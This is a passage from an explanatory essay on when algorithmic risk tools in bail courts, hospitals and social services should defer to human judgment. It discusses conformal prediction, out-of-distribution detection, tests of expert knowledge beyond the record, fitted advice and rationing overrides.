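Suppose there are nine past cases, with strangeness values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the developers accept an error rate of 20%. Then k is 8, and the cutoff is the eighth-smallest value, 0.6. For a defendant with a 30% chance of missing court, "appears" has a strangeness of 0.3 and "misses" has 0.7, so the set contains only "appears" and the tool decides. For a defendant with a 45% chance, the values are 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both outcomes and a judge decides.

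The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 1 − α of the time if the ten cases, old and new, could equally well have arrived in any order. The new case's strangeness is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, so it lands in the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, which produces more sets with both outcomes in them.

A court could easily misread a promise of 90% coverage. Suppose 100 defendants get prediction sets, and 40 of the sets contain both outcomes. Those 40 can't be wrong, so all ten permitted errors may fall on the 60 people whose cases the tool decides, an error rate of 17%. The 90% is also an average. If the tool misjudges all 50 people in a group of 1,000 who share some unusual circumstance, and 50 of the other 950, coverage is still 90%. Developers can run the procedure separately for young defendants or for women,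 but only if the data record who belongs to the group.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. When missed court dates rose in Bernalillo County, a tool whose cutoff was set on earlier cases would have kept issuing the same confident sets, and more of them would have been wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar records

Other flags look for records unlike those the developers used. Many of them reuse the tool's uncertainty or measure how far a new record lies from the old ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. A program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates the two. Larger models and more data did not fix the problem. The bail examples show the same problem. The tool's 37% prediction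 for Weller was uncertain even though the record was familiar, and its 0.4% prediction for the record with the mistyped age of 134 was confident.

Standard detectors also typically can't distinguish one kind of shift from another, according to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A court would need to know which kind had occurred, because only some shifts change what a score means. Those shifts may not appear in the records at all. For example, Bernalillo County's extra hearings did not at first change any fact that staff entered into the PSA.

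There are theoretical limits too. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases, and set out conditions under which one can. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use the following set-up. Developers have examples only of familiar cases. Later, a share v of the cases comes from a source they never saw. The detector's error is

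(1 − v) × (share of familiar cases flagged) + v × (share of unfamiliar cases missed)

Suppose v is 1% and the unfamiliar cases have the same mix of records as the familiar ones. A detector that flags a share f of all cases then has an error of 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f). This is smallest when f is zero, so the detector with the lowest error flags no cases and misses every unfamiliar one.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detecting unfamiliar records can be impossible even if no record is both familiar and unfamiliar, because any finite collection of familiar records is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two kinds. Detection becomes possible under extra assumptions, for instance that a minimum gap separates them. An age of 134 is far from any real defendant's, but there is no such gap when a clerk enters a foreign conviction as "no", because the record is then identical to a clean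 one.

### Two defendants with the same record

Ruth Hanley and Carl Besser are invented defendants, both 41, charged with shoplifting, and without a criminal record. The PSA gives each a failure-to-appear score of 1, and about 89% of people with that score in Bernalillo County came to court. Hanley will be available on the day of the hearing, but Besser's is a broken-leg case because he will be having heart surgery that his doctors scheduled months ago.

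1. A flag computed from recorded data is a function f of the record x.
2. Hanley and Besser have the same record, so x(Hanley) = x(Besser).
3. Therefore f(x(Hanley)) = f(x(Besser)), and the flag marks both of them or neither.

This argument applies to every method above. The two defendants have the same probability of missing court, the same estimate of how well a judge would do, the same conformal set and the same distance from past records. A flag with a random element would give them the same chance of a review. To be sure of reaching Besser, a court would have to flag everybody with his record. If 1,000 people a year share it and each review takes ten minutes, the court would spend about 167 hours to find one operation, and would find it only if the reviewer asked the right question.

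A better model doesn't help, because the argument holds however good the model is. More data would help. If the hospital's letter were in the file, a program that could read it would no longer treat Besser and Hanley alike. People have the same limit, and a judge who decides from a printed report before the hearing can't tell the two apart either.

Flags can still catch records that are unusual in themselves. They may also identify kinds of record for which people often know something more, but they can't identify which individuals that knowledge concerns.

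### Testing whether experts know more than the record

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns the identical-record argument into a test. If a doctor can tell patients with identical records apart more often than chance, she must be using something outside the record. The researchers studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

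The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts. They gave each pair a 50% chance of having its two admission decisions swapped, then counted the wrong decisions in the whole set. They repeated this 1,000 times. If doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, the real decisions should contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones.

None of the shuffles did as well as the real decisions. In a run with 1,000 pairs, a swap would have changed the number of errors in only 44, and in 42 of those the doctor had admitted the patient who turned out to need the hospital and sent the other one home. Yet the doctors' decisions were correct only 55% of the time, against 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% needed it. So a person can do worse than a formula in the comparison Meehl set up and still know things the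 formula leaves out.

One weakness of the result is that the researchers counted an urgent procedure as proof that a patient needed admission, and patients already in the hospital may be more likely to get one. A different specialist decided on procedures, which reduces the problem. It would be much worse in bail court because of selective labels, meaning that the court can observe how people behave on release only if a judge releases them. A court could ask judges to write down a prediction before they rule, then run the test on the people they release.

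In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) used data on the same patients to design a way of dividing decisions between doctors and an algorithm. They sorted patients into seven groups within which small decision trees could predict little more about who needed admission. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, giving 2,187 (3⁷) possible policies. One of these left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and needlessly admitted 53.6% of the others, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. Per 1,000 patients, that means about 10 more dangerous discharges and 136 fewer needless admissions.

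Clinical guidelines call for at least 99% on the first measure, so a hospital couldn't adopt this policy as it stands. A more cautious policy automated only the riskiest 7.6% of cases. It matched the doctors exactly, because they already admitted all of those patients. The researchers also reported every policy's results on the same 724 patients, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

People can add something even when they have no more information than the algorithm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better at spotting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, and three radiologists who saw only the same images correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this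 group who did not have one. But they also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the real collapses, respectively.

A hospital could identify this group in advance by checking whether all eight algorithms returned a yes. But a system that referred X-rays to radiologists only when the algorithms disagreed would have referred none of these. Newer algorithms may have closed the gap. The method also assumes that the mix of cases doesn't change over time, so an agency would have to repeat the test.

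### Advice for the cases people find hard

An agency can also leave every decision to a person and change the advice the tool gives. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that a person working with an algorithm outperformed both the person alone and the algorithm alone. They think this is partly because designers build the advice as if people will always follow it.

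In their experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Using either piece of information perfectly gave 76% correct decisions.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
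|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best guess, with no advice on some types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications only | 81.6% |
| Best guess for sales and communications, with no advice on some types | 80.1% |

The most successful algorithm left engineers out when calculating its advice, because participants didn't need help with them. It still gave a recommendation for every applicant, and participants often correctly overrode its recommendations for engineers. The experiment therefore supports fitting advice to the cases people find hard. It gives less support to withholding advice, which helped when the algorithm gave its ordinary best guess but added nothing when the advice was already fitted to the hard cases.

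Participants had a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of how the algorithm worked, which no judge has. For one personality type, the fitted advice was not to hire, although at least half of those applicants were good, so someone who followed it would have done worse than with the ordinary best guess. A court would have to be confident that its judges override well before giving them advice like this, and the mid-Atlantic evidence is not encouraging.

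### Rationing overrides

If people override too much, an agency could limit how often they may do it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a caseworker should spend a fixed number of overrides. With t cases to go, including today's, and k overrides left, she should use one if

gain from overriding today ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases. The right side is the value of saving the override. Suppose she has one left and two cases to go. Tomorrow there is an even chance that an override would do nothing and an even chance that it would bring an average gain of 10. Saving it is worth 5, so she should use it today only for a gain of at least 5.

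Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of gain distributions, how often a decision-maker overrides the tool depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains. She should save her overrides if most would help a little and a few would help enormously, and use them early if all would help about equally. Broken-leg cases are rare and matter a great deal, so the model's result is close to Meehl's advice to override very seldom.

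The paper compares the model with homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers without a scoring tool placed households in emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to the placements, treated its predictions as the default and counted every departure as an override. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though Monday's cases may differ because households have waited over the weekend. Staff also shifted toward whichever kind of housing had recently opened up. The caseworkers had no cap on overrides, so the data can't show what a cap would do.

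The model also assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override will help. In the earlier break-even example, the caseworker got 16 of her 65 overrides right and ended with 53 errors, against 20 for the rule alone. Suppose her agency allows her only 20 overrides. If she can tell which are her strongest, she keeps all 16 good ones and ends with 8 errors. If she can't, and picks 20 of the 65 at random, about 5 will be right and 15 wrong, leaving about 30 errors. That is fewer than she made without the cap, but still more than the rule makes alone.

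A strict cap also means that someone whose broken leg comes to light after the caseworker has used up her overrides gets no help, however clear the case is. English law would probably not allow this where Parliament has given officials discretion, because the House of Lords required them to stay willing to listen. An agency could instead send overrides above a certain number to a supervisor.

### Who should start the review

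Since no flag can find Besser, somebody has to look beyond the data, which an official can do if she meets the people whose cases she decides. Lee and colleagues describe a randomized trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, in which Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using context the algorithm lacked. Officials can also use their discretion to begin a review unequally. Lee and colleagues note Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

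Besser himself is the best source, because he already knows about the operation. But if a system relies on people to come forward, few will. In Australia, people requested reviews of only a tiny fraction of the aged-care tool's assessments, though many of the requests had merit. An older person with dementia, or a defendant who speaks little English, may never ask for a review.

Court staff could ask every defendant whether there is any reason they couldn't come on the 14th. Besser's answer would go into his record, which would then differ from Hanley's, so a program could pass his case to a clerk, who could phone the hospital and move the hearing. Staff would have to check only the answers of the few who say yes, which weakens the PSA designers' objection that there is no time to check what defendants say. Defendants won't volunteer facts that count against them, such as a threat to a witness,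 so those have to come from the police, the prosecutor or the victim.

An agency also needs to check the cases that nobody flagged, because its own records can't show how many of them went wrong. It could send a random sample to an official who talks to the person before deciding. If 300 such reviews find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. A tool that handles 200,000 assessments a year could still be wrong about nearly 2,000 people.
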